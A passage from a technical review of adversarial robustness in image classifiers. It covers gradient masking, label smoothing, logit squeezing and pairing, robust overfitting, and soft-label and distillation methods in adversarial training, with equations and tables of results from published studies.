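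AutoAttack should work well on a network like that of Xuan and colleagues, where only the softmax saturates, but it could fail against a saturated sigmoid layer. If the outputs are 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others, the DLR loss is $-1$ and small changes to the image do not affect it. The saturation also makes FAB's gradients vanish, and Square Attack may get the same loss from every patch it tries. The evaluator would have to remove the sigmoid first, so a standard set of attacks does not replace an adaptive one.

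### How seven published defences masked their gradients

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues caught masking gradients did so in one of three ways, and each way has a corresponding attack.

Some defences produced what the study calls shattered gradients, because they used steps with no useful derivative or caused numerical errors. To get around this, the attacker runs the network normally but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence cleans up an image without changing it much, the attacker can compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. The same method should work on a saturated sigmoid.

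Other defences randomly changed the input or the network, so each gradient reflected only one random outcome. The attacker counters this by averaging the gradient over many outcomes. A third group processed the input through a long chain of repeated computations, in which gradients shrank almost to zero or became extremely large. The attacker counters this by rewriting the problem in terms of new variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

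These attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The defence that kept 55% accuracy cleans images with a generative network. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind it provides no robustness, although imperfections in the actual network made their best attack fail. They also point out that a single successful attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that none can succeed.

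### Why confidence is a poor measure of an attack's strength

Saturation can also mislead researchers comparing adversarial examples, because they often call an example strong if the network misclassifies it with high confidence. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet50 classified it as a radio with a confidence of 1, then kept altering it. The confidence stayed at 1 while the highest logit rose from about 100 to about 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52.

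A strong adversarial example can also have low confidence. When Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together, the network classified a photograph of an apple as a radio with only 57% confidence, because the logits for "radio" and the second class were so close (about 523 and 522).

They then measured strength by transfer, making 2,000 examples on VGG-16 and testing them on ResNet50. As they continued to optimise the examples, more of them fooled ResNet50, while VGG-16's confidence stayed at 100% for the single-class examples and about 60% for the two-class ones. They did not limit the size of the changes, so the experiment does not show how strong an example can become when only small changes are allowed.

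## Label smoothing and penalties on confident outputs

Training at a high temperature enlarges a network's logits until softmax saturates and the gradients vanish. Label smoothing instead keeps the logits small and the gradients well away from zero, so saturation cannot explain why networks trained with heavy label smoothing can score well under PGD attacks.

### The margin at which the loss is smallest

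With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the smoothed label for class $i$ is

$$y_i^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class gets 91% and each of the others 1%. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the cross-entropy for such a label in terms of the margins $M_i = z_c - z_i$ between the correct logit and the others:

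$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \neq c} M_i + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq c} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for a hard label, which keeps falling as the margins grow. The first term rises with the margins, so the two balance at a finite value. Setting the derivative with respect to one margin to zero, and taking all the margins to be equal to $m$, gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{K} = \frac{e^{-m}}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \ln\left(\frac{K}{\alpha} - K + 1\right)$$

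The table compares this margin with the range of logits that Fu and colleagues measured in networks with ten classes.

| $\alpha$ | Label, correct class | Label, each wrong class | Best margin | Measured logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | unlimited | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 1% | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 9% | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

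At $\alpha = 0.9$ the network gives the correct class a probability of about 19% and each of the others 9%, so it can still be as accurate as before. The gradient at the logits, $p - y$ for the hard label that an attacker uses, is $-0.81$ for the correct class and $0.09$ for each wrong one, and these values are too large to round to zero.

### The case for smoothing

Small margins do not by themselves make a network easier or harder to fool. What matters is how fast the margins fall when the image changes. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that moves an image from class $c$ to class $i$ by treating the network as linear:

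$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_c - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

Adversarial training lowers both the margin in the numerator and the gradient difference in the denominator, but it lowers the gradient difference much more, so the ratio rises. The estimate works well for small perturbation budgets. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a one-step attack, the estimated accuracy was 54.97% and the measured accuracy was 56.22%.

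Shafahi and colleagues reasoned that reducing the margins directly might also reduce the gradients. They credit David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow with first reporting, in 2016, that label smoothing increases robustness, and with using it as a substitute for defensive distillation that needs less computation.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, argue that smoothing also puts the decision boundary in a better place. They tested this on a linear classifier with two classes. Feature $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ in one class and $-\mu_j$ in the other, and its variance $\sigma_j^2$ equals $\mu_j$. On unaltered inputs, the most accurate classifier gives every feature equal weight. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can push a feature with a mean of 0.16 to the wrong side of zero, so a robust classifier should ignore it. For ten features with standard deviations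 from 0.1 to 1, their formulas give an accuracy under this attack of 82.7% with equal weights and 90.1% with the best weights.

A variant of label smoothing gave more weight to the more informative features and did better under attack than weighting all features equally, especially when $\alpha$ was small. Masked gradients cannot have inflated this gain, because the worst possible attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula. The example shows that smoothing can produce real robustness in principle, though a linear classifier with two classes is much simpler than a deep network.

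The evidence from deep networks is weaker. Goibert and Dohmatob attacked networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Networks trained with label smoothing always resisted better than ordinary ones, and often did better than networks adversarially trained with three steps of PGD. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the C&W attack ran for too few iterations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN network, and that more "would have broken the models".

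### Stronger attacks on a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues trained large CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of smoothing $\alpha$ and attacked them with 20-step PGD. Accuracy under attack began to rise noticeably once $\alpha$ passed 0.3 and peaked at $\alpha = 0.9$. They then compared that network with an adversarially trained one under a wider set of attacks, all with a budget of 8 brightness levels.

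| Attack | Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
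| PGD, transferred from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Output diversified initialization (ODI) starts each attempt from a point chosen to make the logits vary. The smoothed network misclassified almost every image under ODI, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy hardly changed across the white-box attacks.

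The upper half of the table already shows warning signs. One-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than 20-step PGD did, and going from 10 steps to 20 shorter ones raised accuracy by 11 points. The clearest sign is the transferred attack, which cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15% without using any information about that network.

Rescaling the logits exposes saturation, but it probably would not have helped here. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not change that sign for the margin loss. PGD with the margin loss still left the network with 74.10% accuracy.

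The attack's starting point greatly affected the smoothed network's accuracy but barely changed that of the adversarially trained network. Fu and colleagues ran the original C&W attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.55. The smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the original image and 8.49% when it started from an entirely black image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

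Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found a similar pattern with a smaller network and a simpler change to the attack. Their smoothed CIFAR-10 network kept 41.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, 34.4% under 20 and 7.2% under 1,000, while an adversarially trained network went from 45.3% at 20 steps to 45.2% at 1,000. Smoothing failed sooner on SVHN and CIFAR-100, where 20 steps reduced accuracy to 1.3% and 0.2%, respectively.

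The two groups got different results for transferred attacks. Images made for an ordinary network left the smoothed one with 66.7% accuracy in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, but only 8.15% in Fu and colleagues'. Summers and Dinneen's transferred attacks seem to have been weaker overall, since an ordinary network still correctly classified 26.8% of the images made for another ordinary network. They concluded that smoothing is still useful as a defence against black-box attacks. Fu and colleagues also recommend it where someone needs a low level of defence quickly and with few resources. Their own transfer result casts doubt on even that recommendation, because an attacker needs only an ordinary network trained on similar data.

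More recent work gives little reason to expect a different outcome for networks trained without adversarial examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all such networks to below 10%, which is partly why it used FGSM and PGD for its main robustness scores. In two of its training setups, robustness rose under FGSM and PGD but stayed the same under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

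### Why small margins mislead an attack

Fu and colleagues say that they did not find the underlying cause. A likely explanation is the target that the loss sets for the margins. At $\alpha = 0.9$, training pulls every margin on every training image towards 0.75, whether the image is a typical cat or nearly a dog. If this succeeds, the margins are nearly flat around the images and fall off only near the decision boundary. The slope in the flat region then indicates little about where the boundary lies.

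PGD is badly suited to such a surface. It takes full steps even where the slope is slight, so small ripples in the plateau can decide its direction. With short steps it climbs the nearest ripple and stays there, at a local maximum of the loss where the model's answer is still correct. Longer steps can carry it past the ripple, and a distant starting point can put it on a different slope. This fits the C&W results and those of another attack that Fu and colleagues designed, which worked better with larger steps and kept improving as they added more steps.

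Equal probabilities for the wrong classes may add to the problem, because an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss then pushes towards all nine wrong classes about equally. The MultiTargeted result shows that aiming at one class at a time helped. But the equal push can't be the main obstacle, since PGD with the margin loss concentrates on the most probable wrong class and did no better than ordinary PGD.

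*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another way the margin loss can fail. The loss's gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the correct logit. If the second part is much larger and points the opposite way from the first, the attack lowers both logits and may end at a point that the network still classifies correctly. Fu and colleagues consider this too broad an explanation for label smoothing.

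### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed methods that add a penalty on the logits to the training loss instead of changing the labels.

- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen, unaltered images.
- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of an adversarial version of it.

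Only the last method requires adversarial examples during training, which makes the first two much cheaper.

Shafahi and colleagues found that logit squeezing and label smoothing depend on Gaussian noise added to the training images. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone, and 76.81% with both. Their explanation is that a penalty shapes the network only around genuine images, and the noise extends its effect to the altered images an attacker would produce.

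On CIFAR-10, a network trained with strong squeezing and noise was more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, both on unaltered images (90.49% against 87.25%) and under a 20-step attack on the margin loss (49.73% against 46.90%). With 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under strong attacks.

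They also checked for masked gradients. Nine random restarts lowered accuracy under the cross-entropy attack only from 52.3% to 49.86%, and with an unlimited budget accuracy fell to zero. The second check doesn't rule out masking, because PGD can succeed with an unlimited budget even if an uneven loss surface stops it within a small one.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already searched much harder. They tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated the best attack from 10,000 random starting points for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 16 brightness levels, twice the usual number, for CIFAR-10.

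| Training | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
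| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appears more robust than adversarial training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that networks trained with logit squeezing or logit pairing had distorted loss surfaces with many local peaks. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. An attack that estimates gradients by random sampling also failed to reveal the weakness when run from a single start, leaving the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy.

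The MNIST network of Shafahi and colleagues would probably have collapsed under many restarts too. With the same squeezing strength and amount of noise, they had measured 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% in the table. It is less certain that their CIFAR-10 network would have collapsed, because they squeezed it much harder and used more noise. However, they increased the number of steps and the number of restarts separately, and never ran a long attack from many starting points.

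Adversarial logit pairing looked the most impressive of the three. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released network with the same budget of 16 brightness levels. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 made the attack much more effective. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack, which counts any wrong answer as a success, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

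PGD still succeeded but needed more steps, and the loss surface again seems to be the reason. Around some images, it was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and the loss was lower close to the image. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the method differs from ordinary adversarial training in two ways. It minimises the classification loss on unaltered images, whereas Mądry and colleagues minimise it on adversarial ones. It also trains against targeted attacks, which are easier to resist than attacks that accept any wrong class.

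Pairing did better on small images. In the table, its accuracy under the strongest attack is 0.9 points above that of adversarial training on MNIST and 4 points above it on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues think pairing may provide some robustness, though far less than Kannan and colleagues claimed. They could not rule out that even this gain comes from the distorted loss surface.

Summers and Dinneen asked how much of the benefit comes from pairing at all. If $a$ and $b$ are the logits of an image and of its adversarial version, the penalty expands to

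$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 - 2\,a^\top b + \|b\|^2$$

The first and last terms are the same as in logit squeezing, and only the middle one rewards similarity. Pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits in the CIFAR-10 network, from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training instead of pairing recovered slightly more than half of the improvement. Adding squeezing to a network that already used pairing made it worse.

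### Removing dark knowledge on purpose

Chen, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, designed a loss that flattens the probabilities of the wrong classes. Let $q_j = p_j/(1-p_c)$ be the share of the wrong-class probability that goes to class $j$. For one image, the loss is

$$L = \frac{p_c^{\,\gamma}}{\log(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq c} q_j \log q_j$$

The sum is lowest when all the wrong classes are equally probable, and the whole expression then equals $-p_c^{\,\gamma}$. It reaches its minimum of $-1$ when the network also assigns the correct class a probability of 1. The factor $p_c^{\,\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ usually set to $1/3$, delays the flattening of the wrong-class probabilities until the network begins to classify the image correctly. This loss removes the dark knowledge, which is the ratios between the wrong-class probabilities, but unlike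 label smoothing it does not limit confidence.

The network itself did not need those ratios to be accurate, since its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 7.99% to 7.18%. The table gives its accuracy under attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels, except for the C&W attack, which has no such limit.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
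|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| Momentum version of BIM | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 5.91% |
| C&W | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The gain shrinks as the attacks get stronger. It also persists when attackers can make changes so large that the gain should disappear. When Chen and colleagues raised the maximum change per pixel fivefold, to 0.2 (51 brightness levels), accuracy under the momentum attack fell only from 15.44% to 12.69%. The attack was most likely getting stuck. The C&W attack also failed on 25.6% of MNIST images, although it should always succeed when the size of the change has no limit.

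Combining the loss with adversarial training gives a cleaner test, because the network already has real robustness. Accuracy under PGD went from 41.50% to 41.57% with a budget of 0.04, and from 12.93% to 13.16% with a budget of 0.08. These differences are too small to count as an improvement. They also bear on the argument of Xuan and colleagues that an attack lacks a clear direction when all the wrong classes are equally probable, since the loss flattens those probabilities directly.

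### What smoothing erases

Label smoothing flattens the wrong classes too, and Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined what the network loses in the process. The last layer holds a vector of weights $w_k$ for each class, which they call a template, and the logit is the product of $w_k$ with the features $x$ that the layer receives. Since

$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x^\top w_k + \|w_k\|^2$$

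and $\|w_k\|^2$ is usually similar for all classes, a higher logit means that the features lie closer to the template. Smoothed labels ask for equal logits for all the wrong classes, so they push each image towards its own template and to the same distance from all the others.

In plots of features learned with hard labels, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster, with different images closer to different neighbouring classes. Label smoothing made the clusters tight and evenly spaced. One ImageNet example used two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With hard labels, the poodle images varied continuously in how much they resembled a tench, and smoothing removed almost all of this variation.

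Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images, half from each of two classes, was the input. The maximum is $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$. Late in training with label smoothing, the estimate stayed slightly above $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, the amount needed to identify the class.

This loss reduces a student's accuracy even when it does not reduce the teacher's. Müller and colleagues repeated Hinton's MNIST experiment, in which the teacher made 67 errors and its student made 74. When they trained the teacher with label smoothing, it made 59 errors, but its student made 91.

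Later studies agree that label smoothing tightens the clusters but differ somewhat on what this means. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found the same tightening and loss of information in an ImageNet network. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out that smoothing also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish.

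The tight clusters and wide gaps describe unaltered training images, so they don't establish protection against small changes. Even ordinary new images spread out from the clusters towards the centre in the CIFAR-100 plots of Müller and colleagues. An attacker looks for inputs well outside the clusters, and ODI found one for nearly every image in the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

### Informative and uniform softness

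Even if uniform smoothing gives no lasting protection, soft labels that reflect real similarities between classes might do better. The smoothing variants that Goibert and Dohmatob tested allow a rough comparison. Each takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability from the correct class and gives it to the wrong classes in one of four ways: evenly to all of them, to the one the network currently finds most likely, to the one it finds least likely, or mostly to the unlikely ones. The second variant keeps the most information about similarity, but it did best only against the C&W attack, and the two that favour unlikely classes did somewhat better overall. Goibert and Dohmatob saw no major differences, and their attacks were too weak to show whether any variant made the networks truly harder to fool.

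People can supply informative labels directly. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. If 40 of 50 people classify a blurred cat as a cat and ten classify it as a dog, the label is 80% cat and 20% dog.

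They trained eight kinds of network on these labels and on ordinary hard labels. Compared with hard labels, these labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 training images, which the networks had not seen, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical ImageNet photographs, such as zebras for the class "horse".

Peterson and colleagues also compared human labels with other soft labels. The table shows the cross-entropy of one network, VGG, after further training on each kind of label; lower is better. The first column uses human labels for images the network has not seen, and the second uses hard labels for a newer set of test images.

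| Labels for further training | Human labels | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| One human distribution per class | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| One human distribution per image | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Labels for individual images predicted human judgments best, as expected if dark knowledge belongs to individual inputs as well as classes. On the hard-label test, their advantage over one distribution per class was small, and it was reversed in another network, PyramidNet (0.35 against 0.32).

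Peterson and colleagues report that networks trained on human labels were significantly more resistant to adversarial attacks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that more than 80% of the CIFAR-10H images have an uncertainty score below 0.1. Most of the human labels are therefore nearly hard and still require large margins, so the mechanism must differ from that of heavy uniform smoothing. The gain would count as robustness only if it persisted against attacks with many restarts and against transferred images, the tests in which the gain from uniform smoothing disappeared. A control network trained on uniform labels of the same average softness would then show whether the information in the human labels was responsible.

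Soft labels from another model had mixed results in malware detection. *DeepTrust* (2025) trained a neural network to recognise malicious Android apps, using labels that combined the true answer with the predictions of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. When the predictions made up 10% or 20% of the label, the network detected more of the malware that an attacker had altered to escape it. Larger shares made the network easier to evade, although its performance without an attack hardly changed. The paper compared these labels only with hard labels, so mixing in a uniform distribution might have helped as much as the forest's predictions.

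## Soft labels in adversarial training

Softer labels and smaller logits gave little lasting protection to networks trained without adversarial examples. Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool, and it normally uses the original image's hard label for each attacked image. Replacing those hard labels with soft ones usually raises accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, by one or two percentage points. Much of the benefit comes from reducing a kind of overfitting that particularly affects adversarial training.

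### Robust overfitting

Deep networks can usually keep training long after they fit their training images without getting worse on new ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images can fall as training continues, which they called robust overfitting. The decline is closely linked to the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Robust overfitting also occurs in one-step FGSM training and in TRADES, a variant that uses the hard label only for the unaltered image. TRADES also penalises the KL divergence between the network's outputs for that image and for its attacked version.

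In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.35% at its best point to 41.42% at the end of training. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period, so that measure alone would not have revealed the decline.

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, note that early stopping alone can match the gains of most recent improvements to adversarial training. A fair test of soft labels therefore compares a network trained on them with an early-stopped network.

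### Why a hard label may be wrong for an attacked image

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to noise in the labels. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat, but an attack changes its true class probabilities to 90% cat and 10% other animals. Labels drawn from those probabilities would be something other than "cat" a tenth of the time. Adversarial training uses "cat" every time, so in this sense a tenth of its labels are wrong. The attack alters every training image, so even a slight shift in the probabilities produces a lot of label noise. A large network eventually memorises the wrong labels and does worse on new images.

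Dong and colleagues derived a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, $p_e$. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the dataset grows, it is

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the labelled class in the unaltered images, and $L$ limits how fast that probability can change with the image. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the probability's smallest and largest curvatures near the image. For small budgets the first term dominates, so the noise should grow with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images. Robust overfitting follows the same pattern, disappearing when the budget is small or when the training set contains only images that other networks classify confidently.

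In another experiment, Dong and colleagues removed the constantly changing attack by using an adversarially trained network to alter 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once. They then trained a new network on these fixed images in the ordinary way. When the alterations could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images or on images with much larger random noise, which does not push an image towards another class.

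They also trained a large network far longer than usual, and its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 passes through the data. In ordinary training, this second fall often appears only when many labels are wrong, which fits their explanation.

The theory is weaker than the experiments. If every original image is unambiguous, $q$ equals 1 and the bound does not guarantee any label noise. Most CIFAR-10 images come close to this, since people agree almost completely on their labels. The proof also assumes that the labelled class's true probability curves upwards in every direction near the image, which is unlikely where that probability is close to 1. A person would normally still see a cat after a change of 8 brightness levels. Dong and colleagues did not measure the true class probabilities of real attacked images, but their experiments do support the narrower claim that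 fitting hard labels on attacked images causes overfitting.

### Soft labels from the network's own predictions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies, smoothing the logits with distillation and self-training and smoothing the weights with weight averaging. They tested both remedies on five datasets with three kinds of adversarial training, and used transferred attacks to check for gradient masking.

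In the self-distillation part, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and has already gone through adversarial training. The label for an attacked image $x'$ is a mixture

$$\tilde{y} = w\,t^{(T)}(x') + (1-w)\,y$$

where $t^{(T)}(x')$ is the teacher's output at temperature $T$, $y$ is the hard label, and $w$ is the weight on the teacher. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggested $T=2$ and $w=0.5$. Dong and colleagues instead chose both numbers by minimising the cross-entropy on attacked validation images, much as Guo and colleagues had used temperature to correct overconfidence. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, with accuracy on unaltered images measured at the point of best robust accuracy.

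| Dataset and labels | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hard | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10, $T=2$, $w=0.5$ | 82.89% | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10, fitted $T=1.47$, $w=0.8$ | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 57.33% | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100, $T=2$, $w=0.5$ | 57.24% | 25.77% | 23.58% |
| CIFAR-100, fitted $T=1.53$, $w=0.83$ | 58.80% | 26.36% | 26.24% |

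The fitted labels almost eliminated robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 they gained 7.4 points over hard labels at the end of training, but only 1.7 points over the early-stopped network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain over early stopping was 1.1 points.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, get soft labels from a network whose weights are a running average of the student's, so they need no separate teacher. This averaged network predicts poorly early in training, so they start by giving its predictions a lower weight $w$ and a higher temperature. On CIFAR-10, the temperature then falls from 2.5 to 2, while $w$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

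If the averaged network misclassifies an image, the method reduces $w$ by the difference between the network's highest probability and its probability for the correct class. Suppose $w$ is 0.95 and the averaged network assigns an image of a cat 50% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a cat. The weight drops to 0.85, and the label becomes 49% cat and 42.5% dog, so the correct class stays ahead. The averaged network receives the unaltered image, and both the attack and the training step use the resulting label.

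Wu and colleagues compared these labels with hard ones in three kinds of adversarial training. Two of the three also averaged the final network's weights, and one of those added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered, hard | Unaltered, soft | AutoAttack, hard | AutoAttack, soft |
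|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.52% | 82.41% | 48.81% | 50.38% |
| With averaged weights | 83.71% | 82.89% | 49.93% | 50.85% |
| With averaged weights and AWP | 82.91% | 83.26% | 50.72% | 51.18% |

The gain from soft labels shrinks from 1.57 points to 0.46 when they are combined with the other techniques, and from 1.13 to 0.25 in a larger network, WRN-34-10. Soft labels and smoother weights therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit, which makes sense given that the labels themselves come from averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, soft labels still added 1.14 points to the full combination for ResNet-18 and 0.87 for WRN-34-10, possibly because similarities between classes matter more when there are 100 of them. Wu and colleagues also varied the temperature, with uniform label smoothing as the limit of infinite $T$, and concluded that robustness needs a temperature low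 enough to preserve the relations between classes.

### Robust distillation step by step

A separate, larger teacher can also supply the labels. In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues introduced adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in which a small student network learns from a large robust one.

1. Train the teacher adversarially, then freeze it.
2. For each training image $x$, run PGD against the student to get an attacked image $x'$.
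3. Show the teacher the unaltered image $x$ and record its output as a soft label.
4. Show the student both images. Compare its output for $x$ with the hard label and its output for $x'$ with the teacher's soft label.

With $t$ for the teacher's output and $p$ for the student's, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ARD}} = \lambda\,H\big(y,\,p(x)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,p^{(T)}(x')\big)$$

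This is ordinary distillation, except that the student's half of the KL term uses the attacked image. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that the KL term amounts to adversarial training on soft labels. At $T=1$ the gradient at each logit is $p_i(x') - t_i(x)$, whereas in ordinary adversarial training it is $p_i(x') - y_i$. Training therefore pushes the student toward finite margins, as with any soft label.

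RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, drops the hard labels. With the recommended weights, its loss is

$$L_{\text{RSLAD}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \tfrac{5}{6}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The attack on the student also uses the teacher's soft label as its reference instead of the hard one.

Low-temperature distillation, which Chen and Lee (2021) describe in *LTD*, starts from TRADES and replaces the hard label for the unaltered image:

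$$L_{\text{LTD}} = H\big(t^{(T)}(x),\,p(x)\big) + 6\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The KL term here compares the student with itself, and the teacher has no part in it.

| Method | Teacher | Target for the unaltered image | Target for the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Adversarially trained | Hard label | Teacher's output for the unaltered image |
| RSLAD | Adversarially trained | Teacher's output | Teacher's output for the unaltered image |
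| LTD | Ordinarily trained | Teacher's output at a low temperature | Student's own output for the unaltered image |

ARD and RSLAD are designed for a robust teacher, but LTD does not need one. Chen and Lee tried an adversarially trained teacher, but its students' accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell below 82%, which they considered unacceptable. LTD also avoids the fault in defensive distillation. It changes only the teacher's temperature, and the student trains and runs at $T=1$, so the temperature does not inflate the student's logits.

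### How much robust distillation adds

Melis and colleagues directly tested soft labels in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a teacher and students of the same architecture. The teacher was adversarially trained with hard labels, so it also serves as the comparison without soft labels. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels.

| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
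|---|---|---|
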